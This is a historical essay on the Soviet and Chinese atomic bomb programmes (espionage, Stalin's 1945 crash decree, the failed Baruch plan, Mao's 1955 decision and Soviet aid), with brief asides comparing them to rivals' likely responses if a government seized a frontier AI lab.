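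Kurchatov had spent the first part of the war protecting ships from magnetic mines, which was immediately useful, and he doubted that a bomb could be ready before the fighting ended. In the autumn of 1942, officials let him read the MAUD report. He judged that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. Kurchatov, the person best able to assess the intelligence, now believed it but could not show it to most of his staff. Many of them attributed his sudden insights to intuition or to another Soviet group working on the same problem.

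Recruitment was slow. Scientific Russia's *Nuclear research origins* reports that the first ten people received their transfer to Moscow in August 1943, and that documents disguised the laboratory as an "assembly shop" and called uranium "silicon". By the end of April 1944 the laboratory had 74 employees, including 25 scientists. Holloway estimates that the whole Soviet project employed about 1,000 people in early 1945, or perhaps fewer. The Manhattan Project employed at least a hundred times as many.

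The Soviet project was also very short of uranium. A reactor with a carbon moderator, like the one Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, required far more uranium than Kurchatov could get, and the alternative design used heavy water, which he didn't have. In November 1942 the State Defence Committee ordered mining to begin, and a mine in Tajikistan was given a target of 4 tons of uranium salts a year. In 1945 a Soviet team that included Khariton found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Germany, a weight the Tajik mine would have needed roughly 25 years to match at its target rate. Kurchatov believed the find saved a year in building the first Soviet reactor.

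In the autumn of 1944, Kurchatov wrote to Beria, who controlled the intelligence, that foreign governments had concentrated scientists and engineers on uranium on a scale unknown in the history of science (*Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, 1944). He complained that the Soviet effort remained "completely unsatisfactory" and asked for one worthy of a great state. The letter rules out ignorance in Moscow of the size of the Western effort as an explanation for Soviet restraint. Kurchatov knew and had told Beria, but he could not make the project a priority.

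At the end of 1944, Beria took over the Soviet project from Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, who had many other duties, and the work began to move faster. But when Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin for a larger programme in May 1945, they wanted about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff. They were still planning laboratory research and had not asked for huge factories like those the Americans had already built.

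### What Fuchs and Hall could tell Moscow

Soviet spies had meanwhile got inside the American project. In 1944 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, went to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. Later that year Theodore Hall, an American physicist who had arrived there as a teenager, offered information to Soviet intelligence. The two men acted separately, so Soviet intelligence could check one's reports against the other's, which must have been very useful to a service so afraid of planted documents.

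Fuchs solved a problem that Soviet scientists could not solve themselves. They knew that plutonium, a metal made from uranium in reactors, might work in a bomb, but they had no samples to test. Fuchs reported that plutonium nuclei split spontaneously at a high rate, an effect Flerov and Petrzhak had discovered in uranium. The simplest bomb, which fires one piece of material into another, would therefore go off too early if it used plutonium. The Americans had turned to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core. Hall also passed on information about implosion, and in June 1945 Fuchs handed over a detailed description of the bomb.

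Even then, The New York Review of Books notes, Khariton's Soviet team checked everything because they could not be sure his description was reliable. A stolen design can save years of searching for the right approach, but its new owners still have to verify it and find the materials to build it.

Moscow had advance notice of the first test. Several agents reported that the Americans would explode a plutonium device around 10 July, with an expected force equal to 5,000 tons of TNT. Stalin appears to have received this report shortly before he left for the Potsdam conference, where he was to meet Truman and Churchill. The explosion, on 16 July, was about four times as powerful as forecast. The agents may well have reported accurately what they had heard, since the American designers were unsure how large the explosion would be.

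The spies told Moscow much less about what the Americans meant to do with the bomb. Holloway has seen no document showing that Stalin knew of the plan to use it on Japan, and he warns against assuming that Soviet leaders knew the plans because they knew about the project. Similarly, a spy in a seized AI lab may be able to copy a model's weights or test results, but technical staff usually have no access to the discussions in which a president decides what the work is for, and the president may not have decided yet.

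### Truman's remark at Potsdam

On 24 July, eight days after the test, Truman walked over to Stalin and mentioned that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but didn't say that it was atomic. No American president had told Stalin anything about the project before.

Witnesses disagreed about Stalin's reply. Truman remembered Stalin saying that he hoped the Americans would use the weapon against Japan. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, who was standing nearby, remembered only a "thank you". Stalin's interpreter said that he just nodded. American officials had very little basis for judging what Stalin thought, since even the witnesses could not agree on what he said.

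Accounts of what Stalin said afterwards are more consistent. Molotov, Marshal Georgy Zhukov and the diplomat Andrei Gromyko all recalled in their memoirs that he talked of speeding up the Soviet project or feared that the Americans would use the bomb to shape the peace. These memoirs need some caution, because all three men had a reason to portray Stalin as unsurprised. The New York Review of Books mentions a Russian historian who claimed to have overheard Stalin ordering the project to speed up, but gives the story little weight because the historian's book contains serious errors. The review also leaves open whether Stalin understood what Truman had told him.

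Holloway has no doubt that Stalin knew about the bomb, since Stalin had received briefings and signed orders for his own project. But Stalin's behaviour after the conversation suggests that he did not expect the bomb to change events soon. He was preparing to attack Japan in return for territory and other concessions promised by his allies, which he stood to lose if Japan surrendered before he joined the war. If he had expected an atomic attack on Japan within two weeks, he would have had good reason to hurry, but he did not change the date of his own attack.

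Truman's Interim Committee on the bomb had advised him to be franker, telling Stalin that the Americans were working on the weapon and knew that the Soviet Union was too. Holloway thinks this might have reduced the bitterness that followed, even though Stalin would have learned almost nothing new and would still have wanted his own bomb. He also admits that Stalin might have taken the news as a threat. The disclosure would have been valuable mainly for political reasons, because it would have shown that Washington was willing to discuss the bomb with Stalin before using it.

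### Why knowing was not enough

Some of the usual explanations for Soviet restraint fit the timing better than others. The German invasion explains the inaction of 1941 and much of the later delay, but the expansion that Beria and Kurchatov proposed in May 1945, the month the war in Europe ended, was still modest. Lack of uranium explains why the work went slowly, but it is a poor explanation for the low priority, because Stalin ordered a crash programme on 20 August 1945, when his scientists still did not know where most of the uranium would come from.

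Stalin's distrust and disbelief probably did more than ignorance to keep the Soviet programme small in the final months. He had reports that a bomb would work, but he had not seen one work, and he had never completely trusted his spies or his scientists. No document proves that this was decisive, but it fits the sequence of events better than ignorance does, since he had been receiving reports about the bomb for more than three years.

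The Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project within a year of its start, but its first response was a feasibility study and a small laboratory. Stalin knew about the project while its factories were still being built, and he did not try to match it until after the United States bombed Hiroshima. This counts against the idea that a rival will start a crash programme as soon as it detects one. It is weak evidence about how a country at peace would behave, because a government that isn't fighting off an invasion can act on a warning much sooner.

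## Hiroshima, the Soviet crash programme and the failed offer of international control

The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. On 20 August Stalin signed a top-secret decree of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) that turned Kurchatov's laboratory project into a crash programme. That May, Beria and Kurchatov had asked for about 400 more people. By 1951 more than 600,000 were working on the bomb in one way or another.

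### The decree of 20 August

Point 1 of the decree created a Special Committee of nine men, chaired by Beria. Its only scientists were Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, a physicist who had spent about twelve years at Cambridge. Most of the others were senior officials who could get things built, such as Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of the state planning agency Gosplan, and Boris Vannikov, the munitions minister.

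In his 1942 order, Stalin had asked only whether a bomb was possible. Point 2 of the new decree required the committee to develop and produce one, and to find uranium at home and in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and other countries.

Point 3 added a Technical Council, made up mostly of scientists, to check research plans and designs. Point 4 created the First Main Directorate to run the laboratories and factories. Under points 5 and 6, the committee had to draw up a plan for Stalin's approval, but it could give other departments binding orders and take anything that needed a government decision straight to him.

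Points 7 to 9 freed the programme from normal financial controls. The committee itself decided how much money, labour and material the Directorate needed, and Gosplan entered the total under a special heading. The Directorate did not have to register its staff with the financial authorities. A deputy chairman of Gosplan gave up his other work there to run a new department that served the committee. Point 10 put Vannikov in charge of the Directorate and released him from the munitions ministry, though the end of the war had made a munitions minister easier to spare.

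Point 11 barred outsiders from interfering in the Directorate's work, or asking about it, without special permission. Point 12 gave the committee ten days to recommend which institutes, design offices and factories the Directorate should take over. The Soviet state already owned them all, so the transfer changed only who ran them. Stalin had in effect responded to the American bomb with a seizure of his own, but a foreign analyst watching for a change of ownership would have missed it.

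Point 13 of the order put Beria in charge of all foreign intelligence work on the uranium industry and atomic bombs, by both the civilian and military services, and required him to expand it. Beria had suspected since 1941 that his spies' reports were a trap. After Hiroshima confirmed the reports, Stalin wanted more. The order covered technical and economic information but not American intentions. Other Soviet agents were presumably still trying to discover those, but the programme went ahead without waiting for their findings.

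### What Hiroshima added

General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told Congress in October 1945 that the use of the bomb had revealed the biggest secret. The secret was that the bomb worked. Beria could suspect that someone had planted a document, but nobody could have faked the destruction of Hiroshima. TASS (1945), the Soviet news agency, reported Groves's testimony in a secret digest, a copy of which survives among Stalin's papers.

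The bombing also had political consequences that technical reports had not made clear. Stalin worried that the Americans could now shape the postwar settlement to their advantage, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's book of the same name. Shamberg adds that without atomic weapons Stalin felt inferior and vulnerable to blackmail or even a nuclear strike.

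Thanks to Klaus Fuchs, the Soviets knew how few bombs the Americans had: nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948. These were far too few to seriously threaten a country as large as the Soviet Union, and Soviet negotiators took a hard line on Berlin and Eastern Europe. Yet Stalin did not slow his own bomb programme. He apparently worried more about what the American monopoly would become than about an attack in the next year or two.

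In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense, as Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people and wrecked the European part of Russia, but internal documents called the bomb "Problem Number One". In the 1951 figures, 600,000 people worked on the project. About 200,000 were in Eastern Europe, mostly mining uranium in East Germany, and more than 100,000 were prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union. Over 200,000 more worked in construction, and only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made the explosive material.

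### Where the time was saved

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949, four years and nine days after the decree. It was a plutonium bomb based on the American design that Fuchs had described. Carnegie Quarterly reports that, by the best estimates, the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, so espionage probably saved two or three years.

Kurchatov said the uranium oxide found in Germany saved a year, but that year can't simply be added to the time saved by espionage, because the two removed different obstacles. A stolen bomb design was no use without plutonium, which is made from uranium, and the oxide was only enough for a start. In 1946 the Soviets found large uranium deposits in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in their zone of Germany, and Eastern Europe supplied most of the uranium for the early programme. Control of that territory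 probably mattered more than the hidden oxide.

The Soviets also took about 200 specialists from Germany. One of them, Nikolaus Riehl, was a key figure at the plant that made uranium metal for the reactors. After the 1949 test he became the only German to receive the Soviet Union's highest honour.

No similar estimate exists for the contribution of Soviet science, and one would make little sense, because the stolen papers and the uranium would have been almost useless without good physicists. Shamberg writes that the Radium Institute in Leningrad built Europe's first cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles for nuclear experiments, and was producing an intense beam with it by 1937. Soviet scientists later developed a hydrogen bomb independently. With scientists like these and a government willing to do whatever it took, the Soviet Union was going to get a bomb within a few years of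 deciding to, though American secrecy could affect the date.

American forecasts varied widely. Groves told Congress that another country would need five to 20 years to build a bomb. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, estimated four to 20 years, and the Soviets took almost exactly four.

### Stimson's proposal

Stimson thought the date of the first Soviet bomb mattered much less than the state of US-Soviet relations when it arrived. In the *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (11 September 1945), he warned that unless the United States invited the Soviets into a partnership, they would work feverishly on a bomb in "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character". Soviet distrust would grow, he wrote, if the Americans went on negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip".

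At Potsdam, Stimson had asked whether it was safe to share the bomb with a police state. He still wanted the Soviet Union to become freer, but had decided that demanding this as a condition would only cause resentment. He now proposed that the United States stop improving and making bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. The United States would also lock away its existing bombs if all three governments promised never to use one unless all of them consented. The three might later share the commercial benefits of atomic energy.

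He wanted the offer to come directly from Washington, with British backing. He argued that the Soviets would not take seriously a scheme that came out of a conference of many small nations or followed a series of threats. He admitted that he was gambling on Soviet good faith and that the Soviets might get their bomb a little sooner as a result.

Stalin's decree was already 22 days old, and Stimson mentioned evidence that Soviet work might have begun. His plan came too late to prevent a Soviet programme and could only give Stalin a reason to stop it.

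After the cabinet discussed the question on 21 September, Stimson's deputy Robert Patterson told Truman in the *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* that he agreed completely with Stimson. Others disagreed, and OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, describes the policy as uncertain and divided, with Stimson and Secretary of State James Byrnes at opposite poles.

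On 8 October Truman said publicly that the United States would not tell other countries how to make atomic bombs. The TASS digest included a Washington newspaper's warning that the Soviets would probably take this as pressure and work "with redoubled energy". Time's *International Heads Up* reported that the Moscow magazine *New Times* had already mocked Americans who thought a monopoly of the bomb would help spread their idea of democracy.

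Over the winter, the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to send the question to a new 12-member United Nations commission. This was very close to the kind of forum Stimson had advised against.

### From Acheson and Lilienthal to Baruch

In March 1946 the State Department published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, named after Dean Acheson, then under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who led its expert advisers. The report proposed that an international authority take over the dangerous parts of atomic work, so that no country did them alone. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. OSTI says the report deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

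Any reassurance this offered reached few people in Moscow, because Soviet newspapers had not mentioned the plan. On 28 April the American ambassador, Smith (1946), reported in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* that there had been "absolutely no Soviet reaction". Smith expected the Soviets to refuse any arrangement that did not both give them all the technical data and leave them free of supervision.

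Smith also wrote that the Soviets knew the American system of government would not allow Washington to use its temporary lead to force an agreement on them. Holloway's research suggests instead that Stalin expected the Americans to threaten him with the bomb. Smith had assumed that a rival could see his country's good intentions, a mistake that Jervis warns about.

Truman had already chosen Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, to lead the negotiations. Baruch kept most of the plan and added punishment for violators. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all atomic work dangerous to world security, starting with uranium mines. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives. Its monopoly would make cheating easier to recognize, because anyone else running a dangerous plant would be breaking the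 rules, whatever purpose they claimed. Punishment would be swift, and no country could use its UN Security Council veto to escape it.

The United States would wait until all this was working before it stopped making bombs, disposed of those it had and handed over its knowledge. Until countries had ratified the treaty, it would disclose only what they needed to understand the proposal.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered on 19 June with a plan that put a ban on atomic weapons first. A secret cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), summarized his *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). Countries would promise not to make, keep or use atomic weapons, and would destroy their stocks within three months of signing. One committee would handle the exchange of scientific information, and another would work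 on preventing harmful uses, including through policing and sanctions.

Only the United States had any stocks to destroy. The Soviet Union would also have promised not to make bombs, but Gromyko's draft provided for no inspectors who could have found its secret programme. On 26 June Smith called the proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and said it obscured the basic issue of inspection. In August Gromyko said the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, a newspaper report from the time.

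### Why Moscow saw a monopoly

The Soviets' strongest argument against Baruch's plan was the order of its steps. The Authority would survey the world's uranium early on and take control of it. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its mines and give up Kurchatov's work while the Americans still had their bombs. Even after scrapping them, the United States would have kept the only people who had ever built one. Baruch also made the American promise to give up the bombs subject to constitutional processes, so the Senate could have rejected the treaty.

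Gromyko told the Security Council in February 1947 that the American proposals were one-sided and motivated by a wish for a monopoly. The UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947) records his complaint that the Americans would postpone a ban for "an indefinite period of time", until they had the whole control system they wanted. He added that the monopoly could not last.

The rules on punishment also worried Moscow, because without a veto the Soviet Union would depend on bodies in which it had few friends. When the UN commission voted on Baruch's proposals at the end of 1946, ten members voted in favour and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, find that radical schemes for international control can get broad support. But the Soviet Union, whose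 agreement mattered most, could still block this plan in the Security Council.

American behaviour outside the talks also fitted the Soviet reading. Groves had tried to keep the world's uranium in Western hands. American bombers hit a plant near Berlin that made uranium metal, and at the end of the war American troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany assigned to the Soviets. Holloway says that Soviet intelligence knew about both. Stalin would naturally have seen an American proposal to put all uranium under an international body as another attempt to keep it out of Soviet hands.

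Stalin's private cables with Molotov from late 1946, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, suggest that he was also seeking advantage. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a Soviet scientific adviser, had warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Molotov then attacked Baruch's plan at the UN as a way for the Americans to keep their atomic monopoly, but a few days later he asked Stalin to let him propose international inspection under the Security Council. Stalin agreed. They wanted to deny the Americans any political benefit from the bomb, and a reasonable-sounding alternative helped them do it. According to the Wilson Center, their close attention to the talks does not show that they thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

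The Soviet reading was therefore both convenient and fairly accurate. Baruch's plan would have left the Americans ahead for an unknown time, and Gromyko's would have disarmed them while leaving Soviet work unchecked. Each government wanted the other to take the dangerous step first. An American government that seized an AI lab and offered to halt the lab's work could meet the same objection if it kept the models and staff until other countries had accepted inspection.

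### Would openness have changed Stalin's mind?

Some people thought an arms race could be avoided. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr and Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, wanted to disclose the history of the bomb's development without the manufacturing details. In Moscow, Kapitsa argued for international cooperation on peaceful uses of atomic energy. He wrote to Molotov that seeing it only as a weapon was as absurd as seeing electricity only as a way to power the electric chair. By mid-1946 Kapitsa had lost his place in the atomic project.

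Holloway thinks Stalin would still have wanted a bomb, because he feared the American monopoly more than the weapon itself, and the obvious way to end the monopoly was to build a Soviet bomb. Even if Truman had given up on using the bomb for political pressure, it would still have existed, and Stalin would have counted it in the balance of power. In the race game described earlier, holding back alone was worth so little to Stalin that no believable American promise would have persuaded him to do it.

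Gromyko came to the same conclusion forty years later. He was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. This is unusually good evidence, because Gromyko was admitting that the ban he had proposed in 1946 had little chance of being honoured. Holloway's explanation fits better than the Carnegie Endowment's (2005) suggestion that Stalin turned down Baruch's plan because he was already close to a bomb, since the first Soviet test was still more than two and a half years away.

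Stimson's argument still holds in part. He expected the Soviets to get the bomb and wanted them to be cooperative partners when they did. Holloway himself thinks that atomic diplomacy made relations worse. Soviet leaders tried to show that the bomb did not intimidate them, and their toughness helped convince Western governments that the Soviet Union was aggressive and expansionist. Stalin tried to keep the 1949 test secret, but American aircraft detected the debris. The news made Americans more anxious while the Soviet Union still had no significant atomic force, and Truman soon approved work on the hydrogen bomb.

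A Soviet bomb was therefore probably unavoidable after Hiroshima. Early openness might have made the arms race that followed slower and less bitter, though Stalin's conduct in Eastern Europe gave the West other reasons to arm.

### State ownership without a bombing

While Baruch's plan was before the UN, Congress put American atomic energy under permanent state control through the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The Act made the government the owner of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and moved atomic work from the army to a commission of five civilians. *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, describes a bitter debate between supporters of military and civilian control.

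Civilian control could have looked like a sign of peaceful intent, but the same commission would manage both weapons and peaceful uses, and late changes added heavy penalties for spreading nuclear secrets, as President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains. Congress called the bomb's military significance "evident" in the opening lines of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* and said that nobody could yet determine the effects of civilian use.

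Evidence of how Soviet leaders read the Act is scarce. The closest evidence is the TASS digest of October 1945, which described an earlier bill in detail. That bill would have given a commission control of all American uranium and thorium and of the Manhattan Project's property. It allowed prison sentences of up to 30 years for passing on atomic information with intent to harm the United States, and one of its sponsors wanted the death penalty. The digest also reported that Groves had urged Congress to pass the bill to preserve the American scientific lead.

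TASS did not remark on the government taking control. Its harshest words were for a scientist who had warned that the Soviet Union might overtake the United States, a warning it called slander. Soviet officials may have seen nothing unusual in state ownership of uranium, since their own state owned every factory. The Manhattan Project had been a government programme from 1942, so they learned little new about American power from the Act.

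The Soviet crash programme was almost a year old when Truman signed the Act, so the Act cannot have caused it either. Stalin had set up only a small laboratory in response to years of reports about the Manhattan Project, but within two weeks of Hiroshima he ordered a vast industrial programme. He seems to have reacted far more to a working weapon than to the organization that built it.

The comparison has limits. Germany's defeat and Japan's surrender had freed people and materials, so Stalin could support a crash programme in August 1945 that he could not have supported in 1942. The bombing showed both that the weapon worked and that Truman was willing to use it, and nobody can tell which mattered more to Stalin. A successful test alone might have been enough to prompt the programme, but the secret American test came only three weeks before Hiroshima, too little time to see what Stalin would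 have done.

Taking over an AI lab would resemble the army's takeover of atomic research or the 1946 Act more than Hiroshima. But the order of events could be different. The Manhattan Project was a state programme for three years before anyone saw its product, whereas frontier labs have already shown the world much of what their models can do. If a seizure followed an alarming demonstration, Beijing might have started its own crash programme before Washington took over a lab.

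## China's 1955 decision to build the bomb, and Two Bombs, One Satellite

Mao Zedong's government decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1955, more than nine years after Hiroshima. By then nobody in Beijing could doubt that such weapons worked. Stalin had received proof that the bomb worked and a reason to fear it at the same time, in August 1945, and China's case helps to separate the two.

China tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and launched a satellite in 1970. The Chinese call the whole effort Two Bombs, One Satellite. The word translated as "bomb" also covers missiles, and the "two bombs" originally meant one bomb and one missile.

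### What came before 15 January 1955

In 1946 Mao called the atomic bomb a paper tiger, partly so that American weapons would not frighten his own followers. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) reports that his secret service nevertheless began recruiting Chinese scientists abroad who knew about rockets and nuclear energy. When Mao visited Moscow in early 1950, Stalin showed him a film of the first Soviet test to suggest that Soviet bombs could protect China. Shen and Xia think Mao came away wanting bombs of his own.

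China entered the Korean War against American forces later that year, and American nuclear threats began soon afterwards.

| Date | Event | Before or after the decision |
|---|---|---|
| November 1950 | President Truman says the use of the bomb in Korea is under consideration | Before |
| January 1954 | Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announces "massive retaliation", the threat of a nuclear answer to communist attacks | Before |
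| 3 September 1954 | China shells Jinmen, an island held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan | Before |
| 12 September 1954 | The American Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend a nuclear attack on mainland China, and President Eisenhower refuses | Before, but secret |
| December 1954 | The United States and Taiwan sign a defence treaty | Before |
| 29 January 1955 | Congress authorizes Eisenhower to use force to defend Taiwan | After |
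| 16 March 1955 | Eisenhower says publicly that he sees no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets, as one would use a bullet | After |

Historians often attribute Mao's decision largely to the Taiwan crisis. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, considers the crisis central, and The China Project's *The story of China's first atomic bomb* describes the nuclear threats of 1954 and 1955 as critical. The dates only partly support this. Eisenhower made his public threat two months after the decision, and almost a month after the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, had given Mao a formal plan for developing nuclear weapons. Mao presumably did not know of the Joint Chiefs' advice. In January he could judge American intentions from the Korean War, Dulles's policy and the new treaty with Taiwan.

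These were enough to worry Chinese leaders. On 31 January the premier, Zhou Enlai, told ministers that the United States was "trying to employ the threat of war to scare us" over Taiwan (*Address by Zhou Enlai at the Plenary Session of the Fourth Meeting*, 1955). But Mao had helped to create the danger by shelling Jinmen. He both feared American bombs and wanted to take Taiwan, so he resembles the insecure and greedy rival that Glaser considers the most important case.

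### Uranium, physicists and a Soviet offer

Shortly before the decision, prospectors had made progress in the search for uranium in Liaoning, in the north-east, and Guangxi, in the south. On 15 January 1955 the party's Secretariat held an enlarged meeting to hear from the geology minister, Li Siguang, his deputy, Liu Jie, and the physicist Qian Sanqiang. Mao said that other business had left no time for nuclear weapons, but that "sooner or later, we have to pay attention to it". He said that Soviet help was now available and that China could succeed without it if necessary. The meeting approved a weapons programme code-named 02.

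In the remarks Shen and Xia quote, Mao talked about opportunity and did not mention the United States. His best-known explanation dates from April 1956, when he told the Politburo that "if we don't want to be bullied, we have to have this thing". The Nuclear Museum quotes a version of this line to support its view that he acted largely in response to American nuclear threats. He may well have meant it, but he said it fifteen months after the decision, while arguing for a cut in military spending from 30 per cent of the state budget to about 20 per cent, so that a faster-growing economy could pay for a bomb.

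The Soviet help owed much to politics in Moscow. Nikita Khrushchev was competing to succeed Stalin and wanted Mao's support when he visited China in October 1954. Mao surprised him by asking for help with nuclear weapons. Khrushchev replied that Soviet bombs already protected China and that it would do better to spend its money on economic growth, but he offered a small research reactor. On 17 January 1955, two days after the Secretariat met, the Soviet government publicly offered China and several Eastern European countries help with peaceful atomic energy. Zhou told ministers that officials had discussed the offer many times before the announcement, so Mao probably knew about it on the 15th.

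Zhou was frank about how little China had to start with. The leaders could do little more than recognize the terms in the documents when Li and Qian first briefed them. Zhou asked the minister of higher education whether he understood atomic energy, and when the minister said no, Zhou told him to attend the lectures. The work would require at least 300 to 500 specialists, so Zhou wanted to pull physicists out of university administration, where several of the best were running departments and committees.

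American threats explain Mao's desire for a bomb better than his decision to build one in January 1955. Three months earlier, he had asked Khrushchev for help and told the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that China had "just started scientific research" on the bomb. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, add that he expected even a few weapons to raise China's prestige. Without a crisis over Taiwan, he would probably still have started a programme once he had uranium and a willing supplier, though perhaps a little later. An analyst predicting how soon Beijing might respond to the seizure of an AI lab would similarly need to know what chips and engineers China could get, as well as how frightened its leaders were.

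### Soviet help and its withdrawal

At first the Soviets helped only with civilian work. In April 1955 they agreed to supply a research reactor and a cyclotron. In January 1956 Chinese leaders asked for more scientific and technical aid, including exchanges of scientists (Wilson Center, *Request by the Chinese leadership to the Soviet Leadership for Help*, 1956). Mao intended from the start to use this help for weapons. In April 1956 the party's Central Committee assigned more than 10,000 people to atomic work. Other departments had to give up nearly 7,000 of them, and the rest were new graduates.

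Khrushchev offered more help when he needed Mao's support again. In June 1957 he defeated rivals in the Soviet leadership, and Mao promptly backed him. On 15 October Moscow signed an agreement to provide China with equipment for enriching uranium, sample missiles, and a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints. Shen and Xia see the agreement as repayment for Mao's support.

The Soviets still held some things back. Their lecturers could describe only a bomb design from 1951, and the head of the Soviet rocket forces told a general bound for China to discuss only equipment that had already arrived. Relations got worse in 1958, when China shelled Jinmen again without consulting Moscow and Khrushchev began to think Mao too belligerent to trust with nuclear weapons. The Chinese also recovered an unexploded American Sidewinder missile but delayed sharing it for months, and when the Soviets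 received it, the sensor that guided it to its target was missing.

According to one Russian account, the bomb model sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year while officials waited for permission to send it. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet party told the Chinese that it was postponing delivery because Western governments might abandon talks on a nuclear test ban if they found out. By 23 August 1960 the last Soviet nuclear experts had left China, taking important blueprints with them. Only nine of the 30 nuclear industrial projects that Moscow had promised to help with were complete.

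Chinese officials named their first bomb project 596, after the date of the Soviet letter, June 1959. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw weapons research, wrote to Mao that the Soviet behaviour was infuriating but that "indignation is useless". He wanted China to rely on its own scientists and to gather more technical intelligence in capitalist countries. Mao told a party meeting that advanced technology from Khrushchev would have been "a difficult debt to repay".

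Shen and Xia conclude that the Soviet withdrawal slowed the programme but may have strengthened Mao's determination. They also think China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the earlier Soviet help, so the programme was only partly self-reliant. John Lewis and Xue Litai, whose 1988 book *China Builds the Bomb* is the main account in English, argued that Moscow offered full-scale aid because it needed Chinese uranium. Shen and Xia reject this, citing Chinese foreign ministry records that show the Soviets gave up their investment in the mines in 1956 but left their experts in place.

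### Priority, secrecy and coordination

By 1961 China was in a famine that killed tens of millions of people, following the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to rapidly industrialize and collectivize the countryside. The nuclear programme survived because the party kept putting it first. According to *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, guidelines from 1958 had already made other construction projects secondary to nuclear weapons.

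On 16 July 1961 the Central Committee ordered other organizations to hand over people and buildings to the Second Ministry of Machine Building, which ran the nuclear industry. The ministry received 86 senior scientific and technical staff, a skilled shaft-digging team from the coal ministry, the use of a Beijing hospital, and a large sanatorium from the trade unions. Selected factories had to fill its orders first, and its freight travelled as military transport. The order dealt little with money, because in a planned economy a budget was of limited use if the ministry could not get engineers.

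Some leaders wanted to suspend the programme that summer. Chen Yi, the foreign minister, argued that China should build the bomb even if people had to pawn their trousers. The leaders knew about the famine by then. Nobody can say how many lives the programme's food, transport and skilled labour might have saved if used for relief.

Ministries did not always want to cooperate, so in November 1962 the leadership created a special committee under Zhou, with seven vice-premiers and seven ministers, to settle disputes between departments. Like Beria's Special Committee in Moscow, it could call on the whole state economy. It also prepared decisions for Mao. In September 1964 Zhou wrote to him with three options: test a bomb that autumn, wait until spring and practise dropping bombs from aircraft, or delay for strategic reasons. The bomb exploded at Lop Nur, in the western region of Xinjiang, on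 16 October.

The programme could not keep everything secret. Zhou had pointed out in 1955 that three ministries had about 80,000 people on drilling teams, all of whom needed to recognize uranium ore. Only their findings had to be secret. Factories had numbers instead of names, and officials used code words even in reports to Zhou. Before the second test, in May 1965, "the melons have ripened" meant detonation and "the market" meant the test site.

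The program's high priority did not always protect the people involved. Peng Dehuai, who had submitted the 1955 weapons plan, lost his post in 1959 after he criticized the Great Leap Forward. China tested its hydrogen bomb in June 1967, during the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies in the party and among the educated. A year later a mob beat the missile scientist Yao Tongbin to death. Work on the satellite continued, and China launched it in April 1970.

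### Why the United States did not attack

American leaders had considered stopping the programme by force. In January 1963 President Kennedy told the National Security Council that the main purpose of a test ban was to halt or delay the Chinese bomb. Burr and Richelson describe an April report in which the Joint Chiefs listed options including propaganda, sabotage, a blockade, conventional air raids and a tactical nuclear weapon. Their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, advised that overt force was unrealistic, though it would work better with Soviet cooperation.

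In July 1963 Kennedy therefore instructed his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. He said China would become "more restrained" once it had a bomb, since countries without one shouted the loudest.

In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid with American transport and technical help. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly to a plant as remote as Baotou without being shot down. He did not know that Baotou, which American analysts thought produced plutonium, made a uranium compound used in enrichment. The enriched uranium in China's first bomb came from a plant at Lanzhou, and the National Security Archive notes that American intelligence did not believe Lanzhou had been running long enough to supply it.

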